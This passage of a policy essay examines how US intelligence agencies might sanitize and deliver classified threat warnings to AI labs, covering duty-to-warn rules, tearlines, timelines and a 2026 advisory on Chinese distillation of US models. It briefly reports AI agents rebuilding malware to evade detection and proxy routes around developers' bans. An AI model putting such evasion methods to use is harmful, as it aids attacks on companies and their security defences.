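A general duty to warn could remove the agency's discretion over some of these decisions, but the existing one, Intelligence Community Directive 191 of July 2015, does not cover theft. It does cover serious bodily injury, which it defines as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment.

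emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) quotes this definition but argues that the duty should still reach a major hack of a company such as Sony. The argument is that the NSA, in its rules for handling intercepted data, had secretly counted threats to property as threats of bodily harm. It is ingenious but weak. A rule that permits the NSA to share data does not oblige it to do so, and the directive's own definition is plainly about injuries to people.

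Congress has since added to the duty, again out of concern about killings. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374* summarizes a provision that requires an agency to tell the FBI director immediately when it warns a US person in the country of an imminent threat. The director must keep a record of each notice. The provision opens by stating Congress's concern about lethal plots, mainly by Iran, against people including former senior officials.

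ODNI's *ICD 190*, the directive on urgent reporting of critical information, covers malicious cyber activity that has significant consequences or harms national interests. The theft of a frontier model's weights might qualify. Officials could then urgently brief the White House about an attack on a lab without anyone having a duty to tell the lab.

Besides the moral difference between a death and a theft, one likely reason for the gap is that a person can escape a murder plot without knowing much about it. FAS recounts how a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995, claiming to be from the State Department, warned an American that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. He needed to know only that he was in danger, and the directive allows agencies to deliver such warnings anonymously. A lab needs at least the name of the vendor, which is much closer to the information the agency is protecting.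 Foreign services also try to steal from American companies so often that a duty to report every credible attempt would put many sources at risk.

Even when a life is threatened, an agency may waive its duty to warn if the warning would unduly endanger sources, methods, operations or government personnel, according to FAS. Extending the directive to the theft of model weights would make warning the default, which would be a real change, but an agency could still refuse if it judged that the harm to intelligence work outweighed the benefit of warning the company.

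### When the secret belongs to an ally

Suppose a European service, rather than the NSA, had overheard the two officers and passed the report to Washington. The NSA could not then decide on its own to warn the lab. Under the third party rule, an agency that receives intelligence from a foreign partner may not pass it to anyone else without that partner's consent. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, calls this the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation.

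Most of the agreements that contain such promises are secret. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* describes a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain as a rare glimpse of the rule. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records a government's submission explaining that, without such promises, states might refuse to hand over information.

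The rule resembles ORCON, but an American official has fewer ways around a refusal. The DNI can hear an appeal against the NSA but can only ask a foreign service to reconsider. An agency that ignored the refusal would risk losing all future reports from that ally, including those about other threats, which could be worth far more than any single source.

The ally may also have less to gain from warning the lab. If it counts the risk to its source but not the harm to the lab, the full warning in the example costs it $250 million and the sanitized one $50 million, with no gain in either case. In practice it would give some weight to American goodwill, and perhaps to its own use of the lab's models, but it has less reason than Washington to take the risk. Sending a request abroad may also use up much of the ten days.

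### If the lab already has a spy inside it

The best argument for silence is that the agency has to consider later victims. A source close to the planners may also reveal the next operation, against another lab or a power company. If the agency uses that source to save one lab from a bad update, the foreign service will close the leak and try again without the agency knowing. If the source is a person, exposure could also mean prison or death, and a value of $1 billion does not include the agency's obligation to someone it promised to protect.

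This argument is stronger if the foreign service already has an insider at the lab. Even without reading the warning, she might see an unscheduled halt to updates and a closed meeting of the security team, and report that something was wrong. The service might then bring the theft forward. Suppose the insider halves the chance that a full warning works, to 20%, and doubles the chance of losing the source, to 50%. The expected result falls from minus $50 million to minus $400 million. The agency often can't rule out an insider, because it has not vetted the lab's staff, and the insider could be on the team that would receive the warning.

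However, a source is valuable only because people can act on its reports. An agency that would not use a source to stop the theft of a leading lab's weights should be able to explain what it is saving the source for. Early warning of a war would be a good reason, but future warnings to other labs would not be if the agency expects to withhold those to protect the source too. The theft may also be harder to reverse than the loss of the source, since the agency might rebuild its access over several years but the lab can never get the stolen weights back.

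An agency that fears there is an insider at the company has reason to choose carefully whom it warns, but usually not to withhold the warning, because silence would let the insider keep their access. The United States shared intelligence with Ukraine even though, as Jones notes, Russia had penetrated the Ukrainian intelligence services. On 12 January 2022 Burns met President Zelensky in Kyiv and told him in some detail about the invasion plan, including Russia's intention to seize Hostomel airport. The FBI could likewise brief one senior person at the lab, after checking her background, and agree with her on a dull explanation for the change, such as a review of all suppliers.

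That reply is less convincing when a human source would probably die, or when so few people know of the plan that no cover story would be believed. It is much more convincing when the target is the weights of a leading model, because the loss to the country could easily exceed the value of the source. In that case, someone who does not run the source should make the final decision, as Biden did over Ukraine. But in the vendor case, the NSA decides about its own source, and only another agency that has already seen the report can appeal. The lab can't challenge the decision because it doesn't know about it.

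## How is a classified report turned into one a company may read?

Once the NSA has decided to warn the lab, it still needs a text that people without clearances may read. This is usually a tearline, named for the practice of withholding the most sensitive part of a document and tearing off the rest, literally or figuratively, for wider circulation (Aftergood, *DNI Directive Promotes Use of "Tearline" Documents*, 2012). Congress endorsed the practice in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required the president to issue guidelines for providing information in its "most shareable form".

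The working rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012). Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, covers how analysts should write so that others can reuse their work. Both were still on ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

### Who writes the tearline, and who can refuse it

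The agency that produced the report writes a tearline, a version meant for wider sharing. ODNI requires the tearline to carry looser controls than the original, but a lower classification only "when possible". The NSA could therefore write a Secret tearline for its Top Secret report, which an FBI agent could read but an uncleared engineer at the lab could not. Directive 208 goes slightly further by calling for the lowest classification that still protects the source.

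The facts and judgments in a tearline must be consistent with the original report. ODNI applies the same test to confidence levels and probability language, so if NSA analysts think an attack is likely, the sanitized version can't call it merely possible. This should stop an agency from toning down a warning until nobody acts on it. But the agency can leave facts out, and neither directive explains when an omission becomes misleading.

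A report like the intercept should have a tearline from the start, because ODNI requires one with any intelligence report that contains threat information and bears the ORCON marking. But ODNI exempts several kinds of report, including "sensitive series reporting", which the directive doesn't define. An intercept from a handful of planners seems like a good candidate for that exemption. Recipients can still request a tearline for an exempt report, or request details that an existing tearline omits.

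The request goes to a designated contact at the originating agency and must list the intended use and recipients. Requests are either routine or urgent. A routine request should generally get a response within seven calendar days. An urgent request is one that needs a response within 24 hours because of "an imminent or immediate threat" to US persons or the country, including its critical infrastructure, and the requester must justify the urgency. This standard fits the vendor case better than the duty to warn does, because the threat need not be to anyone's life and a company incorporated in the United States normally counts as a US person in intelligence law.

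Requesters may also propose their own wording. The originator must look for ways to accommodate it but makes the final decision. The FBI could therefore send the NSA one sentence, such as "Do not install updates from this vendor until further notice", and ask only for permission to share it with the lab.

If the NSA refuses, it must do so by the same deadline and, as with an ORCON request, give a justification. The FBI can appeal first to the NSA's director or a senior designee, and the FBI's director can then take the dispute to the DNI. The directive sets no deadline for either appeal.

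### Someone has to ask on the lab's behalf

All of this happens between intelligence agencies, so the request has to come from one that has seen the report.

The FBI is the obvious choice to deliver such a report. It belongs to the intelligence community, and GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress, describes it as leading counterintelligence investigations and sharing the related cyber threat information. The 2013 executive order *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013) also made the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, and the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for getting unclassified reports to targeted companies. Procedures that ODNI and other agencies published under the 2015 information sharing act provide for telling an organization about threats to it, but only "if appropriate".

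NSPM-11 adds other possible requesters. In it, the White House made the Department of Energy partly responsible for the partnerships with AI companies. That department has its own intelligence office and could make a request. The White House also told the agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so each might assume that another has already asked. The two civilian bodies that labs may know best, CISA and CAISI, are not intelligence agencies. CISA could ask its parent department's intelligence office to make the request. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has no such office, so CAISI would have to persuade another department to make it.

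Banks are better served than AI companies. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by seven inspectors general, describes a Treasury office that takes intelligence about cyber threats to finance, rewrites it at an unclassified level and passes it to the industry once Treasury's intelligence staff have verified the text. AI companies don't appear to be served by an equivalent office whose main job is to read classified reports with their needs in mind.

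Some evidence suggests that such readers make a difference. After the 9/11 attacks, Congress created a group of police officers, firefighters, health workers and others who sat with federal intelligence analysts and looked for reports that people outside Washington needed. Between October 2009 and September 2010, the group requested lower-classified versions of 74 products, and agencies met the "vast majority" of the requests, according to the Program Manager, Information Sharing Environment's *2010 Report on the Interagency Threat Assessment and Coordination Group (ITACG)* (2010). The group could make these requests only because its members had access to the government's classified systems. The products were about terrorism, and many were general enough for officers on patrol. Agencies would probably be less willing to lower the classification of an intercept about one company.

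In 2015, a presidential memorandum gave a new center a similar job for cyber threats. *Establishment of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* (Federal Register, 2015) required the center to ensure that agencies downgraded indicators "to the lowest classification possible" for release to government and companies. In 2025, ODNI declared the center redundant and moved its core functions to other parts of ODNI, saving an estimated $10 million a year. Officials told Defense One (2025) that the center had been critical for sharing cyber information across the US government and with other governments. ODNI argued in its announcement that others already monitored cyber threats, but it didn't say who would now press agencies to downgrade indicators.

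### Exceptions that fit espionage

The most promising rule for a lab covers "unevaluated threat information", which presumably means reports that analysts have not yet assessed. If such a report identifies specific US persons, domestic targets, locations or methods of attack, ODNI requires agencies to send it out with an unclassified tearline. They must also rate the source as "potentially credible" or, if they can't tell, "undetermined". The intercept names a domestic target and describes a method of attack, so the rule would seem to require the NSA to send it out with a tearline.

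But the same directive lets agencies leave certain categories of information out of a tearline, including counterintelligence information and SCI. Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work, defines counterintelligence to include information gathered to protect against foreign espionage and sabotage. The whole intercept fits that definition, and it is also SCI. On a literal reading, the NSA must issue an unclassified tearline but may leave out everything the lab needs to know.

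The drafters probably meant the exclusion more narrowly, to cover only details that reveal the channel, such as the officers' names and the time of the call. A tearline is by definition a version of a more tightly controlled report, and SCI reports are among the most tightly controlled. If agencies left out every fact that came from SCI, tearlines would have little purpose. The exclusion is also optional, but an official who prefers not to share can still rely on the literal text, and the mandatory rule may no longer apply once an analyst has evaluated the intercept.

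The directive sets stricter rules for terrorism reports. When one comes from a sensitive source, any intelligence agency can ask the National Counterterrorism Center to convene the interested agencies, and the center must chair a meeting to agree on wording and distribution. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security must pass terrorism tearlines to state and local police. When the department is preparing a public terrorism alert, originators must meet the deadline it sets. The directive has no comparable procedure for a foreign intelligence service's attack on a company.

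### The intercept, line by line

Suppose the NSA takes the generous view and assigns an editor to write the tearline. The left column shows the invented report, with labels in place of names.

| Original report | What the editor does | Tearline |
|---|---|---|
| At 14:20 on 3 March, Officer A told Officer B over a named messaging service | Removes the source | Potentially credible information indicates |
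| that their service controls the vendor's update server | Keeps the vendor, blurs the service | that a foreign actor controls the vendor's update server |
| and will use it against the lab's training cluster | Generalises the target | and intends to use it against at least one US customer. |
| within ten days. | Widens the date | An attack could come at any time. |
| The tampered update will contact a certain domain. | Looks for the same fact in open sources | A security firm has publicly linked this domain to earlier attacks. |
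| Only a few colleagues know of the plan. | Deletes the line | |

Removing the source takes more than deleting two names. If the tearline read "a foreign actor says it controls the server", the word "says" would reveal that someone had overheard a conversation. But the editor must not present an officer's claim as a fact the NSA has confirmed, because that would break the consistency rule by overstating the evidence. The phrase "potentially credible information indicates" avoids both mistakes.

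Describing the target raises a similar problem. Replacing the lab's name with "US technology companies" would change the facts, because the officers mentioned one target. "At least one US customer" is true, but it hides the lab only if other customers receive the warning too. Several companies might then stop fetching updates at once, making it harder for the foreign service to tell whom it had lost. However, each extra recipient could also leak the text.

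An editor can safely make a deadline vaguer only if the new wording doesn't suggest a later date. The ten days end on 13 March, so a lab that read "during March" and planned for the end of the month would be too late. "At any time" hides the date without suggesting that the lab can wait.

The domain is the hardest detail to share. When similar information of similar credibility exists at several classification levels, ODNI tells analysts to use the lowest. If a security firm has already published the domain, the NSA can cite the firm's work and protect its own source. But if the foreign service registered the domain only for this operation, nobody else will have written about it. The NSA could then hide it among other domains the service uses, if it knows of any, or leave it out.

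Another technique is to publish analysts' conclusions and withhold the reports behind them. Pfaff and Ripley (2024) recommend this in *Unveiling Public Safety* and advise agencies to release high-confidence judgments with the important caveats. It works well when many sources agree, because no single one stands out. The vendor case rests on one conversation, so a general judgment that foreign services attack AI companies through their suppliers would conceal the source but leave the company without the supplier's name.

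The vendor's name also raises a legal question. If the vendor is American, naming it releases information about a US person, and ODNI requires tearlines containing such information to comply with the law and the Attorney General's guidelines. The NSA's lawyers would want to check this, and they might also worry about fairness. Pfaff and Ripley note that revealing a company's security weaknesses can damage its reputation, and the only evidence against this vendor is a remark that may have been a boast. It is unclear, though, how much a lab could do with a version that omitted the name.

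### Waiting for the secrecy to expire

Information can also lose its classification with time. Under section 1.5 of Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must set a date or event that ends the classification. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the limit is normally ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Information that would reveal a human source can stay classified longer. The official may also schedule a downgrade from Top Secret to Secret before the classification ends.

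A warning that stays classified for ten years is of no use to the lab. Tying declassification to an event could work better in principle. The NSA might specify that the warning becomes unclassified when someone exposes the attack publicly. Other companies could then learn from it, but it would come too late to protect the lab.

Lowering a report's classification to Secret may not help even a company with cleared staff. Pfaff and Ripley report that some agencies publish finished intelligence only on Top Secret computer systems, so partners with Secret clearances can't access it. Besides changing the marking, someone has to make a version for a lower system. The same paper cites an estimate that 400 million pages of older records are waiting for declassification review. The quick releases before the invasion of Ukraine were deliberate decisions, not the result of scheduled declassification.

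### Ten days on the calendar

Only a decision by the NSA can get the warning out in time. The table shows the time elapsed since the officers' conversation, assuming that the NSA collects the conversation at once and approves a tearline on the first request.

| Step | Urgent request | Routine request | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA writes and circulates the report | 2 days | 2 days | Assumption |
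| FBI drafts a request | ½ day | 1 day | Assumption |
| NSA drafts the tearline, clears it with its lawyers and responds | 1 day | 7 days | Limits in Directive 209 |
| Other agencies with an interest agree | ½ day | 2 days | Assumption |
| FBI delivers the warning | ½ day | 1 day | Assumption |
| **Total** | **4½ days** | **13 days** | |
| Extra time if an ally owns the intelligence | 1 day | 3 days | Assumption |

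An urgent request leaves the lab five and a half days to act, but with a routine request the warning arrives three days after the deadline, or six if an ally must consent. Whether the request is marked urgent or routine matters more than all the assumptions together. Even if each assumed step in the routine column took half as long, the warning would arrive on day ten.

The allied figures are especially uncertain because American deadlines do not bind foreign services. Directive 209 also lets agencies omit foreign government information from a tearline when the ally has restricted its use. The NSA could therefore meet its own deadline by sending a version without the ally's part, but it would have nothing to send if the whole warning came from the ally.

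The few documented delays suggest that the routine column is not too pessimistic. In the review of 2023 and 2024 by IC OIG and the other inspectors general, Treasury's security operations center reported that it had received threat information from CISA "several weeks or months after the adversaries were active". The Defense Department said that other agencies gave it inadequate information and that it sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on. These delays occurred between government agencies, before any company was involved. The review doesn't separate the time agencies spent on declassification from the time they took to notice the threat, so its figures can't go directly into the table.

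The inspectors' overall assessment was much more favorable. They found that agencies generally shared threat information on time, but they counted anything sent "as quickly as operationally possible" as timely. A warning could meet that standard and still reach the lab after the attack. Much of what they reviewed was also routine indicators that machines exchange in bulk, and an agency might move faster for a single urgent case. The 2013 executive order required a system to track the production and delivery of unclassified warnings to targeted companies. That system's records could show how quickly warnings arrive, but no figures from it appear to be public.

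Part of the delay can come after an official has approved a release. Commerce and Justice told the inspectors that they had no way to move indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones, so an approved domain name may still be on a network the lab's engineers can't reach. Someone can retype a single domain or read it out over the telephone, but doing that for several thousand is slow and invites errors. In 2023, GAO reported that CISA and other agencies planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the unclassified parts of such indicators, and it mentioned the plan again in 2025.

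The NSA could save the most time by writing an unclassified tearline together with the original report and clearing it with its lawyers and the other agencies during the first two days. The FBI could then call the lab on day three without having to request a tearline. The analyst who writes the report would have to realize at once that a company will need it, and the NSA would have to decide what it is willing to reveal before anyone outside the agency asks.

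## How much usable detail is left after the secrets are removed?

A warning is actionable if its recipients can use it in time. For an AI lab, the warning must concern that lab or a supplier or product the lab uses. It must arrive before the attack, or at least before most of the damage. It must contain something engineers can block or search for in their records. The lab must also be able to believe the warning without knowing where it came from.

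The tearline for the invented intercept does fairly well on this test. It names the vendor, and it leaves the lab five and a half days if the FBI marks its request urgent. The engineers will have something to search for only if a security firm has already published the domain, because otherwise it is removed from the text. The tearline is weakest on how much the lab should believe it, because "potentially credible" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

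How sure the lab needs to be depends on the cost of acting. If a precaution is certain to stop the theft, it is worth taking when

*chance that the warning is true × loss from the theft > cost of the precaution.*

If the theft would cost the lab $500 million, as assumed earlier, and switching off one vendor's updates takes $50,000 of engineers' time, the lab should switch them off when the chance of theft is above 0.01%. Halting a training run for two weeks might cost $40 million, which would require a chance above 8%. A "potentially credible" warning therefore easily justifies the first step but not the second. Firing an engineer on the same wording would be even harder to justify, because she might be innocent. If a warning came every day, even the $50,000 precaution would add up to over $18 million a year, and the lab would probably stop reading the warnings well before it had spent that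 much.

### From file fingerprints to habits

In 2013 David Bianco, a security analyst, created a diagram called the Pyramid of Pain that ranks the technical details defenders use. A detail ranks higher the more trouble it causes attackers when defenders can recognize it. File fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. The attackers' habits, which security staff call tactics, techniques and procedures, are at the top.

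The gain-loss reasoning suggests how likely an agency is to release each kind of detail, though Bianco did not write about classification. An agency can most easily release a detail that many people could have found.

| Detail | What the attacker must do once defenders know it | How it is likely to fare in sanitizing |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Change one byte of the file | Survives if victims already have the file. If nobody has received it yet, the fingerprint shows that someone can see the attacker's own machines |
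| IP address or domain | Rent or register another | Survives if the attacker has used it against several victims |
| Traces on a machine or in network traffic | Rewrite part of the software | Often survives, because a victim could have noticed them |
| Tool | Build or buy another and learn to use it | Survives as a general description |
| Habits | Plan and train differently | Nearly always survives, in general terms |

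Attackers' habits survive sanitizing best, but they tend to survive in their least useful form. Bianco's ranking treats habits as the details that hurt attackers most, which assumes that defenders know them precisely enough to detect them. No engineer can search for "foreign services attack companies through their suppliers." A usable version might be that a particular service sends its tampered updates only on Friday evenings, and only to machines with more than a hundred processors. An agency could have learned that from very few places, so it would probably cut it.

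The intercept is most useful for revealing a plan, and the pyramid has no level for plans either. No machine can search for an intention, but engineers who know that an attack is due within ten days know to examine this vendor now, before the others.

File fingerprints are also losing value because attackers can use AI to keep changing their malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if any could, rebuilt and changed it until none did. A fingerprint of such malware may be out of date before an agency has cleared it for release.

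The federal departments that complained to the inspectors general about late threat information and about thin detail may have been describing the same problem. A domain or fingerprint that is several weeks old has probably stopped working, while a general description lasts longer and gives engineers less to search for. An agency that waits for permission to release the precise detail may end up releasing it after the attacker has dropped it. (A 2011 pilot with defence contractors tried to avoid this choice by using secret indicators on the companies' behalf.)

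### The advisory of 8 September 2026

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, is the best public evidence of what reaches AI labs. The agencies marked it TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. It shows how much detail labs received, but the agencies do not say whether any of it came from classified reports, so readers cannot tell how much the agencies removed.

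The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For each company, they list the American models it targeted and the skills it sought. DeepSeek's list has 12 models from four American developers. In a few cases, the agencies also connect an American model with the Chinese one trained on it, such as Claude Fable 5 with Moonshot's Kimi-K3.

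They describe several routes to the models. Requests go through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, or resellers that automatically obscure who is asking. Gray-market proxies called "transfer stations" get around the developers' bans on customers in China. Teams also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When a developer blocks one route, software moves the requests to another.

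The agencies recommend that labs detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers and resellers. CyberInsider lists warning signs that include consumer subscriptions with business-scale traffic, new accounts that hit their limits immediately, round-the-clock activity, and accounts shared across several IP addresses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the altered answers might contain shallower reasoning, and that labs should not tell the account holder, who could otherwise switch to another route. It adds that the agencies don't say who would organize the sharing between companies or what legal protection the companies would need.

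Labs could act on much of this, but the advisory does not appear to identify a single account, IP address or proxy service. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to American water utilities, calls the indicators "behavioral" and gives fraudulent accounts, hidden origins and abnormal usage as examples in its notice *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies also don't explain how they know which company was behind each campaign. They write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, but SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

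The same agencies can publish identifiers. Less than two weeks earlier, the NSA and FBI had joined the military's Cyber National Mission Force in releasing *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which provides indicators and details of the hackers' infrastructure. Secrecy is only one possible reason for the difference. Labs may have less need for published identifiers than QTFY's victims, who have to search their networks for traces of unfamiliar machines, because a distiller's accounts are already in the lab's own records. The agencies may also have had no identifiers to give, or may have given them to the labs privately.

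### What a missing identifier costs

Behavioural signs also fit many honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 10 million accounts and distillers control 25,000 of them. A test based on behaviour catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 22,500 distiller accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts belongs to a distiller. If the lab cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, that share would rise to about 69%. A reliable list of proxy addresses from an agency would let the lab start with far fewer mistakes.

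The mistakes matter because the advisory recommends altering answers in secret. A wrongly banned customer can complain, but one who gets worse answers may never find out. SecureWorld adds that publishing the advice might lead legitimate heavy users to wonder whether their answers have been degraded. Distillers can also read the advisory, which is a drawback of any warning sanitized for public release.

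Still, a lab may be able to manage without the identifiers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to early results the company gave in October. The safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, though some developers had to change their software. It isn't known whether the September advisory contributed to these results, and Anthropic had been building such defences since at least February.

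### Dates that do not fit

Readers also can't resolve the advisory's apparent inconsistencies without seeing the evidence. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Neither fits that period well, and neither could have helped train the original R1, which was public in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the drafters may have merged two lists. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run, so Moonshot would hardly have needed fraudulent accounts to train on its outputs.

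The main accusation may still be right, and the labs' own records support much of it. But someone who could read the underlying reports could quickly tell whether the dates were a drafting error or a weakness in the evidence. Without them, a lab that wanted to check its records for DeepSeek's activity would have to guess which months to search.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. A lab can check the accusation against its own logs, but a foreign government or a smaller company without such logs has to decide whether to trust the three agencies.

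### What the labs already knew

OpenAI had begun raising the problem privately soon after R1 appeared, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a House committee a memo about DeepSeek. Google said the same month that someone had sent Gemini 100,000 queries in a distillation attack, according to Lawfare. Anthropic published the fullest account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February, more than six months before the advisory.

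| In the September advisory | Already public? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Yes, in Anthropic's February post |
| Alibaba | Yes, in a June letter from Anthropic to two senators |
| StepFun and Z.AI | Not in either of these |
| Prompts that draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning | Yes, in the February post |
| MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Yes, in the February post |
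| Proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts | Yes, in the February post |
| Which models each company took from several US developers | Only in part |
| Distillers' checks for deliberately degraded answers | Not in the February post |

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the June letter covered almost 25,000 accounts and gave exact dates for the activity, 22 April to 5 June. The State Department had also named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Including Alibaba, four of the six names were therefore already public.

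Anthropic also gave more evidence than the agencies did. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. It said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Anthropic could disclose all this because the evidence came from its own records, which every customer knows it keeps. An agency that had learned the same facts by breaking into DeepSeek's network could not have disclosed as much.

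Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published newer figures that counted seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named. According to EconoTimes, the figures linked more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July 2026, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. A lab with only the advisory would have learned that there were "millions" of exchanges across the whole period.

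Anthropic already knew most of what was in the advisory. The most valuable new material was probably the information about other labs, since labs can't see each other's records. A list of which models each Chinese company used could help a lab work out which of its products to protect first. The warning that distillers test the quality of the answers is also useful, because it means that crude tampering will fail. SecureWorld also mentions that StepFun organized its access around pools of employees' accounts and spread the work evenly among them, which a lab might struggle to see from outside. Smaller developers, cloud providers and resellers would have learned more, since they hadn't necessarily studied these campaigns themselves.

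But some of the apparently new evidence may have come from the labs. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities" in February, and MiniMax's 24-hour switch appears in both accounts. The agencies' advisory confirms Anthropic's finding only if they saw the switch independently. If they learned of it from Anthropic, both accounts rest on the same evidence. Readers can't tell which happened once the sources are removed from a warning.

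Distillation is also an easy case because the activity had gone on for more than a year and a half, and a late warning could still reduce further losses. An equally late and general advisory about the vendor's update server would reach the lab after its weights had been stolen.

### Security practice instead of secrets

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, accepts in a blog post on AI preparedness that some intelligence reports are too sensitive to share. It suggests that agencies can help without releasing intelligence, by passing on what they have learned from their long experience of running facilities at different levels of security.

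In the vendor case, this might work better than a warning. If the NSA had persuaded every lab a year earlier to let training clusters connect only to a short list of approved addresses, the tampered update could not have contacted its domain, even though nobody at the lab had heard of that domain. The NSA would not have needed a tearline or a cleared reader, and the advice would have protected the lab even if no agency had intercepted the plan.

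Good routine practice also makes a later warning safer to use. If a lab always tests outside updates on an isolated machine for two weeks, it can hold back a suspect vendor's update without changing its behaviour. The foreign service sees the usual delay and has no reason to look for a leak. An agency could also use secret reports to decide the order of its advice. If it learned that several foreign services were interested in software suppliers, it could move supplier controls to the top of its guidance for all labs without explaining why.

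CSET partly acknowledges the approach's limits. It says that even developing the option to secure some model weights against state attackers could take years, because many untrusted users send requests to the same models. Government facilities for secret work mostly don't face that problem, so their practices won't always transfer. The list of approved addresses would not stop an update designed to ruin a training run, since sabotage software doesn't need to contact an outside address. A two-week test could miss code that waits three weeks before doing anything. A specific warning helps most when a lab has to choose, for example, which twenty of a hundred recommended improvements to fund.

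Agencies should probably give this kind of advice first, because it exposes none of their sources and works against attacks that nobody has detected. But an agency that has the vendor's name and ten days to act should still give the lab a specific warning, because the lab may not yet have followed the part of the general advice that covers this attack.

### What private firms can see

Private threat intelligence can fill part of the gap, and some of it is now more detailed than what governments publish. Anthropic named the malware families that the suspected Russian group used, described how it took over the Wi-Fi of hotel guests, and identified more than 20 organizations among its targets. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel method in July 2026. A lab can buy or read reports like these without security clearances, and its engineers can search for the indicators the same day.

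These firms also identify state-linked groups, which used to be one of the main things agencies could add. Help with identifying attackers may become more important, because Anthropic reports that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, since AI lets individuals run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Without outside help, a lab might not be able to tell whether an intruder is a foreign intelligence service or a criminal, and the two call for different responses. A criminal will probably want payment, while a service that wants the model's weights may try to stay hidden for months.

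But a private firm mostly sees what happens on its own systems and those of its customers. Anthropic caught the suspected Russian group because the group used Claude. The company would have seen nothing if the group had run an open model on the group's own computers. In the vendor case, the foreign service has taken over the update server but hasn't yet sent anything through it to the lab. A security firm might find the break-in if the vendor were its customer, but it probably wouldn't know which lab the service was targeting or that the attack was ten days away.

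Classified intelligence and private firms' published reports are most useful together. The more these firms publish about an attacker, the more an agency can safely tell a lab, because it can cite their reports. This helps least with an operation that has not started, because the firms have nothing to publish about it yet.

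## Is threat intelligence classified more highly than it needs to be?

A Top Secret report may be correctly classified even if a security firm has published a domain name that appears in it, because the marking protects how the NSA learned of the domain.

Critics use "overclassification" to describe two problems that need different remedies. Some mean that officials classify information that should never have been secret. Others mean that agencies fail to extract the releasable facts from properly classified reports. The invented intercept illustrates the second problem. Releasing it would expose the officers' channel, so it is properly classified, and stricter rules on what to classify would not change its marking. But a careful editor could still give the lab the vendor's name.

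Official reviews mostly address the first complaint. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), which covers 13 federal departments and agencies, counts information as over-classified if it fails one of the basic standards in section 1.1 of the executive order, for example because nobody could reasonably expect its release to damage national security. Read literally, this definition excludes a Top Secret report that should have been Secret, or a report with an unnecessary ORCON marking.

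### Why officials mark high

Officials at the Justice Department told their inspector general that they would "err on the side of caution" and classify when in doubt, although the executive order requires them not to classify in such cases. Some pointed out that classifying too much had no consequences. The order does allow sanctions for improper classification, but none of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had imposed any. Agencies also didn't pay any of the cash awards for accurate classification that Congress authorized in 2010. An official who releases too much, however, may face criminal charges.

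One official's cautious marking spreads as others copy it. Most classification is "derivative", meaning that someone quotes or summarizes a classified source and carries over its marking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017. In one State Department case, an employee copied the classification of an earlier telegram onto a new one that contained nothing classified. A paragraph also takes the marking of its most sensitive sentence, so a later writer who reuses only a harmless sentence may give it the same high marking. The vendor's name could easily be overclassified this way.

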